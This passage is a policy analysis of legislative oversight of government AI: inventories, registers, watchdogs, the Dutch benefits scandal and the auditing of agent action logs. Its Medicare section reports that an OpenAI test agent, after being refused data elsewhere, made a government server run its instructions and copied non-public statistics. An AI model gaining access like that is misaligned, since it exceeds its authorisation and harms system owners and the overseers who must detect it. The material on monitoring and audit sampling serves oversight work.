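Growth in the total overstates how fast government is adopting AI. GovExec reported a 105% increase in a year, but it started from a count of 1,757 uses for 2024, and the final count for that year was 2,133. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave a lower figure, but even that partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, more than a quarter of the whole increase, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had mainly begun reporting research projects it used to leave out.

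An agency can also be missing from the inventories altogether. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, published its first inventory in March 2026. Its officials told GAO that they could not determine why there were no earlier ones, because staff had left and nobody had kept the documents (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet FedScoop noted that by 2021 the agency was already using a machine-learning tool, since discontinued, against fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop also reported that the House Small Business Committee responded by unanimously approving a bill that would require the agency to report to Congress on its AI every year. The bill would give the committee its own report, although the agency would still write it.

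### The high-impact label

Agencies must meet extra requirements for AI uses they classify as high-impact. Under OMB's definition, which GAO summarises in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a use is high-impact when the system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before deploying it, assess and monitor its effects, train the operators, and provide a fail-safe and a way to appeal. It must also answer extra questions in the inventory. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

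The inventory has 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Another 110 are of kinds that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but agencies decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would instead ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, because that is much easier to determine.

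Her version is easier to test. Two reviewers reading the same claim file could agree that an officer saw a score before stopping a payment, yet disagree about whether the score was the principal basis for stopping it. However, her version would also cover trivial uses, such as software that sorts the officer's post, and agencies would have to test and monitor all of them.

Several agencies changed their labels around the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records-management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot uses at a national laboratory. Veterans Affairs moved four uses out of the deployed category, which exempted them from the requirements. Some of these changes were probably right, since an AI office assistant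 is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. The Veterans Affairs changes may even show that the rule worked, if the department really stopped using systems that lacked safeguards. A committee can find the changes by comparing old and new copies of the inventory, but it needs the agency's written reasons to judge them.

In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Advice like this can remove a class of systems from closer scrutiny without any change in the software or the law.

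An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of its reasons. Even if it keeps the use secret, it must publish how many uses have waivers and how many safeguards it waived for each. Few agencies had used waivers by April 2026, but waivers are a good place for a committee to start, because in each one an official acknowledges in writing that a safeguard is missing.

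### Systems outside the inventory

The 2022 Act exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. OMB's rules also exclude AI in national security systems at other agencies, and most basic and applied research. The inventory therefore omits the military uses behind the dispute with Anthropic, but it shows where civilian agencies used the company's models. GovExec counted 25 mentions of Claude, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

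Systems exempt from the public inventory may still be listed elsewhere. The Defense Department has a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, and GAO's auditors used it to choose four projects for their review of AI purchases. Members of the defence and intelligence committees could ask for the same access. A legislature writing a new register law could require a public register and a complete one for cleared members and the auditor.

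Civilian agencies may also withhold entries from the public if disclosure laws allow it, but they must still send OMB the full entries. OMB forbids agencies from withholding entries to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment. To check for abuse, a committee can ask OMB for the withheld entries and the reason for each.

### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

British government bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. There were 33 records in early 2025 and 125 in March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, found that departments were not transparent enough about their use of data analytics against fraud. The technology department admitted that some expected records were missing.

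Only 11 of the 125 records mention fraud. That could mean that British departments rarely use algorithms to look for fraud, or that they rarely report doing so. The committee suspected both. It wanted departments to use more AI against fraud and to record all of it, without creating what Computer Weekly calls a "reference library for cyber criminals". Departments reasonably worry about publishing the signs that a fraud detector looks for, but they could still disclose the system's existence, purpose and legal basis, and give the rest to the committee in confidence.

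The Netherlands has a public register for algorithms of all kinds. In October 2024, the Dutch Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, including experiments, and that only 5% of these were in the register. The organisations disclosed the unregistered systems when auditors asked, so much of the gap came from weak pressure to register rather than from not knowing what systems they had.

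Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing more than 400 systems at 42 institutions. Officials assembled it partly from documents the government already had, such as algorithmic impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. A committee can use the same kinds of documents to check a register that an agency has written itself.

### Testing a register against other records

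Legislatures looking for unlisted AI systems can start with contracts, because payments to vendors leave a record. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, reported that a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the agency's new inventory, although OMB's rules require agencies to list pilots. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) links the finding to a $300,000 deal the agency signed in January with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Federal contracting documents called it "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", so a search of the contracts for "fraud" could have found it.

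The inspector general also believed the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting every AI use and a better one for identifying high-impact uses.

Contracts and register entries are hard to match because a contract may name a product while the register names a task, and one contract can cover several tasks. The 2024 US inventory linked uses to specific contracts and solicitations, according to *AI in Action*, a summary on the federal chief information officers' website. OMB's list of questions for 2025 includes a field for the vendor's name but not for a contract number. Restoring that field would take little effort and make matching easier.

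Contracts also miss the systems that agencies build themselves, which made up about half of the uses in the 2024 inventory. These may show up in budget lines for data scientists, computing power or access to a vendor's models. Budget lines are usually too broad to identify a system, so a committee would have to ask the agency to break down the largest ones by project.

Privacy assessments can help a committee find systems that handle personal information. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, American agencies must assess the privacy risks before they develop or buy technology that collects such information. Agencies are asked to link each inventory entry to its published assessment, but a committee should also search the assessments for AI systems missing from the inventory. If a vendor later added an AI feature to existing software, the assessment won't reveal it unless the agency updated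 the assessment.

All these comparisons are meant to find omissions. A committee should also pick some entries at random and ask to see the systems, since an entry may describe software that the agency has retired, changed or never finished. GAO did something similar in its review of AI purchases. It chose cases from public inventories and news reports, asked officials whether it had identified the right contracts, and then read 44 contracts and agreements. In one case, officials suggested a recent use that was not in the public inventory.

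### Estimating how many systems are on no list

Comparing two lists can also give a rough idea of how many systems are missing from both. Suppose a ministry's register contains 60 AI systems, its procurement data show 50, and 30 appear in both. Together the lists name 80 different systems (60 + 50 − 30).

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If 60% of the second catch have marks, they infer that they marked about 60% of all the fish in the lake. In the ministry's case, the register includes 30 of the 50 systems in the procurement data, which is also 60%. If it includes the same share of all the ministry's systems, then its 60 entries are 60% of the total:

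total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the lists name 80 systems, so about 20 are on neither. With numbers this small, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true total could be anywhere from about 85 to 115.

The larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that being on one list doesn't affect a system's chance of being on the other. This assumption is often false for government software. A large system with a well-known vendor and its own project manager will probably be on both lists, while a free tool that three caseworkers started using last month will probably be on neither. Suppose the ministry has 40 such tools, all on neither list, in addition to the 100 systems. The register and the procurement data would be the same, so the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 140, with 60 systems on neither list.

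The estimate is also too low if officials copy the register from the procurement data. The overlap might then rise from 30 to 45, and the same calculation would give a total of about 67. The two lists would name 65 systems between them, so the register would look almost complete. A committee should therefore ask how the agency compiled each list before treating a large overlap as evidence that the register is nearly complete.

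The estimate can also be too high. If the register mostly covers systems built in-house and the procurement data cover only bought ones, few systems will appear in both, which inflates the estimate. Failing to recognise the same system under two names has the same effect. The estimate is therefore best used to decide whether to keep looking. An estimate well above the number of known systems justifies a further search, but one close to that number doesn't prove that every system has been found.

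### What staff use without the agency's knowledge

A third list, made by asking staff what they use, can include systems that have no contract or budget line. GAO's 2021 review of facial recognition shows why an agency's head office can't always supply that list. GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen of them used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems owned by someone outside the federal government, such as a state police force or a private company. Only one of the 14 knew which outside systems its employees were using.

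One agency told GAO that its employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 facial recognition searches on one. The officials who gave the first answer may well have believed it. GAO recommended that the 13 agencies that did not know which systems their employees used start tracking them and assess the risks.

Chatbots have probably made the problem worse since then, because an official can paste a claimant's file into a free one without asking anybody. Staff who have broken a rule may not admit it in a survey with their name on it. An auditor could run the survey anonymously and compare the answers with network records of the AI services the agency's computers have contacted. Neither source would reveal an official who uses a chatbot on a personal phone and doesn't report it.

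## How a legislature learns that something has gone wrong

A register lists the systems an agency runs, but a committee also needs to hear when one of them wrongly cuts someone's payments. It can find out through nine main channels. The table first lists patrols, which legislators and public watchdogs carry out, and then alarms, which other people raise. The times are approximate, and several come from the cases described below.

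| Channel | What it can see | Who can block it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated reports | What the agency puts in a report that a law requires | The agency, by leaving things out or filing late | Often a year between reports |
| Hearings | What witnesses know and will say | The committee's majority, or a witness who stays away | Weeks or months after the problem comes to light |
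| Audit institutions | Files, contracts and staff, for a few systems at a time | An agency that delays access, or whoever sets the auditor's budget | Often a year, two for a large review |
| Inspectors general | Much the same, from inside the agency | A president who dismisses them, or in some departments the secretary | Months to more than a year |
| Whistleblowers | Internal memos, orders and objections | Superiors, secrecy laws and fear of dismissal | Anything from a day to several years |
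| Complaints | The harm to the person who complains | An agency that rejects them without looking | Months or years |
| Courts | Evidence about the case before them | Judges who defer to the agency, or an agency that settles | Usually years |
| Journalists | Leaks, public records and patterns across many complaints | Agencies that refuse to release records | Months or years |
| Vendor disclosures | The vendor's own records of what its model did | The vendor | From 48 hours to 12 weeks in two Australian cases |

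A committee that relies on mandated reports gets the agency's own account of its conduct, and Pentagon officials have begun to draft some of their reports with AI, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Hearings let members press for more, but only about things they already suspect. Witnesses may also decline to appear unless subpoenaed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 and sent his chief strategy officer instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

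### Ten AI projects at the Pentagon

GAO's review of AI at the Department of Defense, published on 14 October 2026, illustrates what patrols can find and how slowly they work.

A provision in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation bill asked GAO to review how the department carries out and oversees its "Responsible AI" policy. The review ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

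The policy is based on a 2021 memo in which the deputy secretary of defence set out six tenets, on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that people building AI at the Pentagon knew the tenets were important, but that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction" (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). A project could therefore fall short of all six without clearly exceeding its mandate.

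GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: five armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. An official from each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and produced these answers:

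- Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the project in operation. Four said they had not.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Seven said someone would.
- Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

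Accounts of the second answer differ. KJZZ describes requirements that weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements matched the tenets. Either way, the answer matters because a vendor must build what the requirements specify and a tester must check it. If monitoring appears in a memo but not in the requirements, the vendor can deliver a system that nobody can monitor and still fulfil the contract.

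The three officials who didn't know about monitoring may have had an innocent reason, since Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, the department might never learn of an out-of-scope action, and then neither a hearing nor a mandated report could reveal it.

All these answers came from people who helped build the projects. An official gains little by telling an auditor that his project's requirements depart from policy, so the unflattering answers are fairly believable. The seven assurances about monitoring are weaker evidence, because they are easy to give and concern the future.

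GAO cautioned that ten projects can't show how common these problems are across the department. Officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered at most one in 38. The answers were also 14 months old when GAO published them. During those months, the department adopted a new AI strategy that put speed first and called for models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military uses.

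The department's internal oversight had weakened too. A council meant to coordinate the policy did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four of the ten organisations told GAO that working together could have eased problems they had during the gap. The council still has no charter. By February 2026, the office that runs the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks remained incomplete.

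Some of the obstacles would hamper an outside auditor as much as the department. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said tools for applying the policy were not available on classified systems, and that the Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October. In December 2023, GAO had found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and had made three recommendations. In its 2026 review, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on the workforce and on collaboration, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains. GAO cannot order an agency to do anything,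 and only Congress can give such an order, so the committee that requested a patrol may have to act itself when the patrol ends.

### The condition of the American watchdogs

GAO is well protected from the executive it examines. Only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. In May 2025 GAO refused to admit a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, saying it is part of the legislative branch.

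GAO's weak points are its budget and the succession to its top post. It has about 3,500 staff to cover the whole federal government. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting its $812 million budget roughly in half, but the final law for fiscal 2026 kept it level. Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head. The president nominates the permanent successor, usually from a list that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate must confirm the choice.

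Inspectors general work inside the departments they examine, which gives them good access but leaves them more exposed to interference. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* examined how the department's AI office governs and buys AI, though the public version is redacted. But the secretary of defence may stop an audit that touches on intelligence or operational plans, provided he tells Congress.

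In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at Defense and at Veterans Affairs, the department with the most high-impact AI uses. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again. In October, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports all inspectors general, and several of their public websites went offline. The office later released part of the money. Several inspectors' offices also lost staff in the government-wide cuts of 2025.

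Inspectors general have continued to publish awkward findings. In September 2026, for example, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that a fraud-detection pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. The dismissals may do more damage by influencing what inspectors choose to investigate. An inspector who fears for his job can look into travel expenses instead of the minister's favourite AI project, and a committee has no way to know that he avoided it.

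### How the Dutch benefits scandal came out

The best-documented case of alarm oversight of a government algorithm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it treated small errors, such as a missing signature or a partly unpaid fee, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance. This left tens of thousands of parents with debts they could not pay, and many were accused of fraud.

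From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model considered whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials received no explanation of the scores. The software was only one cause of the harm, much of which came from harsh repayment rules and from officials who treated whole groups of parents as suspects.

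The parents raised the alarm first. In 2014 the tax office stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, found that the tax office had treated the families unfairly and recommended compensation. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court still accepted the tax office's view that the law required it to reclaim allowances in full.

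Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers about the families. Omtzigt's party was in the government at the time. From 2018 the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws reported on the tax office's methods, and their stories gave the two members more to ask about. A junior finance minister resigned in December 2019. In November 2020, a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), led the whole government to resign in January 2021, more than six years after the 300 families lost their allowances.

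Parliament could have learned the essentials much sooner. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had wronged the 300 families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not receive the memo until autumn 2020. Ministers also refused for years to release papers that contained officials' personal views on policy. Critics called this practice the "Rutte doctrine", after the prime minister, Mark Rutte. Cabinet minutes published in April 2021 showed that in 2019 ministers had discussed how much to tell parliament, including whether to release a chronology, and had complained about Omtzigt's persistence. Rutte denied that the cabinet had improperly withheld anything.

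The parents also raised the alarm about the harm long before the software's part in it became known. A mother could see that her allowance had stopped, but she couldn't see her risk score or know that her citizenship had affected it. In July 2020, after press reports, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The regulator could establish this because it had access to the tax office's systems, which the parents and their lawyers lacked.

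### When an alarm is worth believing

Legislators hear from many people who say an agency has wronged them, and some are mistaken or lying. Lupia and McCubbins, whose 1994 article *Learning from Oversight* framed the earlier dispute over expert officials, built a formal model of when a legislator can learn from such complaints.

In their model, an agency proposes a change whose effects the legislator doesn't know, and she decides whether to accept it. An outsider who knows the effects sends her a message, which may be false. She can learn from the message if the outsider wants much the same outcome as she does, or if lying would hurt the outsider enough. She can also learn something from the agency's conduct when acting takes money and effort. The agency must then expect a gain large enough to justify them, so the change is probably not trivial.

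A simple calculation shows why the cost of lying matters. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has exceeded its mandate. A pressure group complains in 90% of cases where the system really has, and also in 90% of cases where it hasn't. Its complaint is worthless, and the committee's estimate should stay at 10%. If the group complains in only 10% of the innocent cases, the estimate after a complaint rises to 50%:

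(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Now suppose the legislature introduces a penalty for false complaints, and the group complains in only 1% of innocent cases. A complaint then raises the estimate to about 91%. But honest people may also fear the penalty, because they can't be sure of proving their case. If the group now reports only 45% of real breaches, a complaint still raises the estimate to about 83%, but the committee never hears about the other 55%. When complaints are already scarce, making them more believable isn't worth losing so many.

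The Dutch parents did poorly on both of the model's conditions. They had money at stake, so a sceptical member could assume they would complain whether or not the tax office had acted properly, and their lawyer was married to the owner of the agency under suspicion. The ombudsman had no stake in the allowances and would have damaged his reputation by making things up. Internal documents were stronger evidence still, because a member who had read Palmen's memo would not have needed to trust anyone's account of it.

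Lupia and McCubbins also assume that the outsider knows the truth. With AI systems, the outsider often doesn't, as with the parents who had no idea that a model had scored them. A person can complain honestly about a cut in payments and be wrong about whether software caused it.

A legislature could make complaints more useful by having an auditor check a sample of them. If a hundred people write that the benefits agency's AI agent sent them false letters, the auditor could compare twenty of those letters with the agent's action log. The check takes days, and if it supports those twenty complaints, the committee has a reason to believe the other eighty without threatening anybody with a penalty.

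### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government had not deployed the agent, so it had no government mandate to exceed. The case still shows how long it takes others to learn of an AI system's misconduct when only a vendor knows about it.

OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions. It copied public and non-public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the government also believes the agent did not access personal data.

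Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts. The government tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. In Australian dates, the delay divides as follows:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September | 29 |
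| Until the news reached the prime minister's office | 9 |
| Until a parliamentary hearing on 6 October | 17 |
| Total | 109 |

The breach occurred on 18 June, US time. The government received notice 84 days later, and parliament held its hearing 110 days after the breach.

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff took until the following Tuesday to confirm the flaw. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman earlier in September, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by then, although Altman may not have known about it.

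Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected, and that it should have given partial information sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Routine checks or complaints would probably not have revealed it, because the portal kept working and no patient lost anything.

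On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a requirement to report AI incidents within a set time. It will also set up a new regulator that can fine companies and test their models. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies can still choose whether to disclose incidents until the rules take effect. The review also proposed making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

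HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing law, but that conclusion has not been tested much. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

A duty to report quickly could remove most of the 29 days that OpenAI took to send its email. It can't shorten the 54 days before that, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the intrusion. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and that this allowed it to report another intrusion, into a New South Wales government system, within 48 hours (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)). The reporting period in the new rules is still undecided. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which should encourage disclosure, since a vendor facing the same fine either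 way might wait to see whether anyone finds out.

When a government does deploy the system, its contract can impose these duties without a new law. The benefits agency could require its vendor to monitor the agent continuously and to report any forbidden act within 48 hours to both the agency and the audit institution. Reporting to both at once would avoid the nine-day delay as the news moves up through the government.

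### Officials who refuse or report

Palmen worked inside the tax office and wrote the memo because she thought the office was breaking the rules. O'Keefe bases his case for congressional approval partly on officials' willingness to refuse unlawful orders. Officials lack many of a president's legal protections, so they risk more by taking part in an abuse of power. He worries that automation will remove officials who might refuse. He adds that AI systems could act together at great speed and hide evidence of what they did, which would make it harder to hold the people who gave the orders to account.

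Officials often fail to refuse or report, which weakens this argument. Many employees of the Dutch tax office stopped allowances and demanded repayment. Some objected, but the practice lasted for years, and Palmen's superiors could keep her memo from parliament by leaving it in a file. An official who goes further risks her career. In the United States, the Office of Special Counsel exists to protect federal whistleblowers, and Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025.

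Automation also creates records that a paper office never had. Nobody at OpenAI saw its agent enter the Medicare portal. The company found the intrusion afterwards by searching the records of billions of test and training runs, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Human witnesses could not have done this. The search cost more than $500,000 a day because it covered about 50 petabytes of data. The benefits agency's AI agent would produce only 200,000 log entries a month, which an ordinary computer could search in minutes.

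O'Keefe suggests that other AI systems might automate some of an agency's reports to Congress. A program could alert a committee whenever a payment was reduced without an officer's decision. For breaches that the legislature anticipated, this is probably better than relying on caseworkers to speak up, because they may keep quiet out of loyalty to a manager.

Such records are a poor substitute for a witness when nobody expected the breach. Palmen's memo contained a legal judgment that her superiors had not wanted to hear. An action log from the same office would have shown that staff stopped about 300 allowances on a manager's instructions, with the right officer's name beside each one. A reviewer who checked only whether staff had followed instructions would have found nothing wrong. Someone still had to ask whether the instructions were lawful, and software that checks for listed breaches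 will miss any that nobody thought to list.

A caseworker can call a journalist or a member of parliament, but an AI system's logs stay with the agency or its vendor unless a law requires them to share copies. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held the records of the agent's runs and decided when to tell anyone about them.

O'Keefe's concern is therefore strongest for an agency that automates a whole task and has no staff who see individual cases. The benefits agency would still have the officers who approve reductions and handle the cases the AI agent refers to them. They would be the first to notice if the referrals began to come mostly from people with foreign surnames, or if a manager told them to approve everything. The mandate could give those officers the right to write directly to the audit institution, with a copy of the relevant log entries, without asking a superior first.

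## Searching the records for out-of-scope actions

When an officer or a claimant reports a bad letter, an auditor has one case to look at. To find out whether there are others, she has to search the action log of the benefits agency's AI agent, which may compare incomes and send letters but may not suspend payments. The agent adds 200,000 entries to the log each month. At five minutes an entry, reading one month's log would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work. She can instead have software check every entry, read a random sample herself, or give the agent invented cases to which she knows the right answer.

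### What the log must hold

Each entry needs enough detail for a stranger to compare the action with every clause of the mandate. An entry from the benefits agency might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,641 for November | Whether entries are missing before or after it |
| Time | 2 November, 10:42:07 | Whether the agent's authority was still in force |
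| Claim | 50731: adult, current claim, no guardian | Whether the mandate covers this person |
| Instruction | "Compare incomes for these 300 claims and write where they differ", from caseworker 12 | Who set the task, and whether it was lawful |
| Data read | Claim file; income fields of the tax record | Whether the agent read anything else |
| Comparison | Declared: £1,150 for September. Taxed: £1,240 for October | Whether the months match and the difference exceeds £50 |
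| Act | Sent the standard letter | Whether the mandate permits the act |
| Confirmation | Mailing system's receipt 88213 | Whether the letter really went out |
| Version | Model 3.2, settings of 1 October | Whether the agency notified the committee of this version |
| Responsible officer | Officer 7 | Whom to question |
| Later effect | Payment suspended on 17 November, no officer's decision | Whether the letter led to a forbidden act |

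The mandate allows the agent to send this letter, but requires it to compare declared and taxed income for the same months. The agent compared September's declared income with October's taxed income, so the difference may only reflect a pay rise. Fifteen days later, the agency's older program suspended the claimant's payment because she hadn't replied, which the mandate forbids without an officer's decision. A log that stopped when the letter went out would not show this, so the payments system has to add a field for the suspension afterwards.

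The log should also record failed attempts. If the agent tried 300 times to open the payments database and its permissions blocked it every time, nobody lost any money, but the auditor would want to know before someone loosens those permissions. If the agent hands part of a task to another AI agent, the log should record the second agent's actions under the same claim number.

Agents don't produce records like this by default. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. It found that the information a person needs to reconstruct an agent's work is too long, too hard to interpret, and spread across plans, tool records and the agent's memory. In one example it cites, researchers asked a team of five AI agents called Magentic-One which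 two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A person would need about half an hour to read them, and might still not learn why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint.

Passi and Singh advise against relying on an agent's explanations of its own actions, because such explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. The sample entry therefore leaves out the agent's reasons and gives the two income figures and their months, which the auditor can look up.

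### Checking every entry automatically

Most clauses of the benefits mandate translate directly into conditions that software can check. For example, it can check whether each act is on the permitted list, whether the agent opened any field outside the claim file and the income record, and whether any payment fell after a letter without an officer's decision. If the entries are complete and unaltered, these checks give exact answers for all 200,000 actions.

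Rule-based searches miss any breach that nobody wrote a rule for. The sample letter would pass a rule that tests only whether the difference exceeds £50. To catch it, someone had to think of comparing the months as well. Passi and Singh describe a similar error in the laboratory. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame of a video. The program still runs without error messages, and the graph looks plausible.

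Some breaches, such as a caseworker typing an instruction that falls outside the agent's task, are also hard to capture in an exact rule. Software can score entries for signs of a breach, much as a spam filter scores email, but it will miss some breaches and flag some proper actions. Suppose 0.1% of the month's actions, or 200, are out of scope, and the software flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and 1% of the proper actions (its false alarm rate).

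| | Out of scope | Within the mandate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,998 | 2,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 197,802 | 197,822 |
| Total | 200 | 199,800 | 200,000 |

Only about one flagged action in twelve is a real breach. The screen wrongly flags about 1% of proper actions, but proper actions outnumber out-of-scope ones by almost a thousand to one.

The number of flags is therefore a bad measure of misconduct. If there were really 200 breaches, a committee member who announced 2,178 suspected breaches would overstate the problem almost elevenfold. The screen would flag about 2,000 actions even if the agent never left its mandate, and a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.09% would then bring the total to about 2,178.

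The screen is still useful even though most of its flags are false. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged entry could read them all in about 180 hours and would find a real breach roughly every hour. If she read entries at random, she would find one about every 83 hours.

If the agency can improve the screen, it should usually reduce false alarms first. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 380 flags, nearly half of them real. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would find 18 more breaches but would not reduce the 1,998 false alarms.

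### Reading a random sample

A person who knows benefits law can recognise breaches that no rule describes. The sample of records has to be large enough to contain some of these breaches, and a short calculation gives the size.

Let *p* be the share of actions that are out of scope. A randomly chosen entry is then within the mandate with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such entries are all within it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one out-of-scope action, the chance of including none must be at most 5%:

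(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 0.1% of actions are out of scope, *p* is 0.001 and the formula gives 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 entries. The formula assumes a log of unlimited length. For a log of 200,000 entries, about 20 fewer would be enough.

Reviewers also miss some out-of-scope actions. If they recognise only 80% of those they read, the share they can find falls from 0.1% to 0.08%. Putting 0.0008 into the formula raises the required sample to 3,744. An auditor can measure the recognition rate by slipping invented breaches into the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

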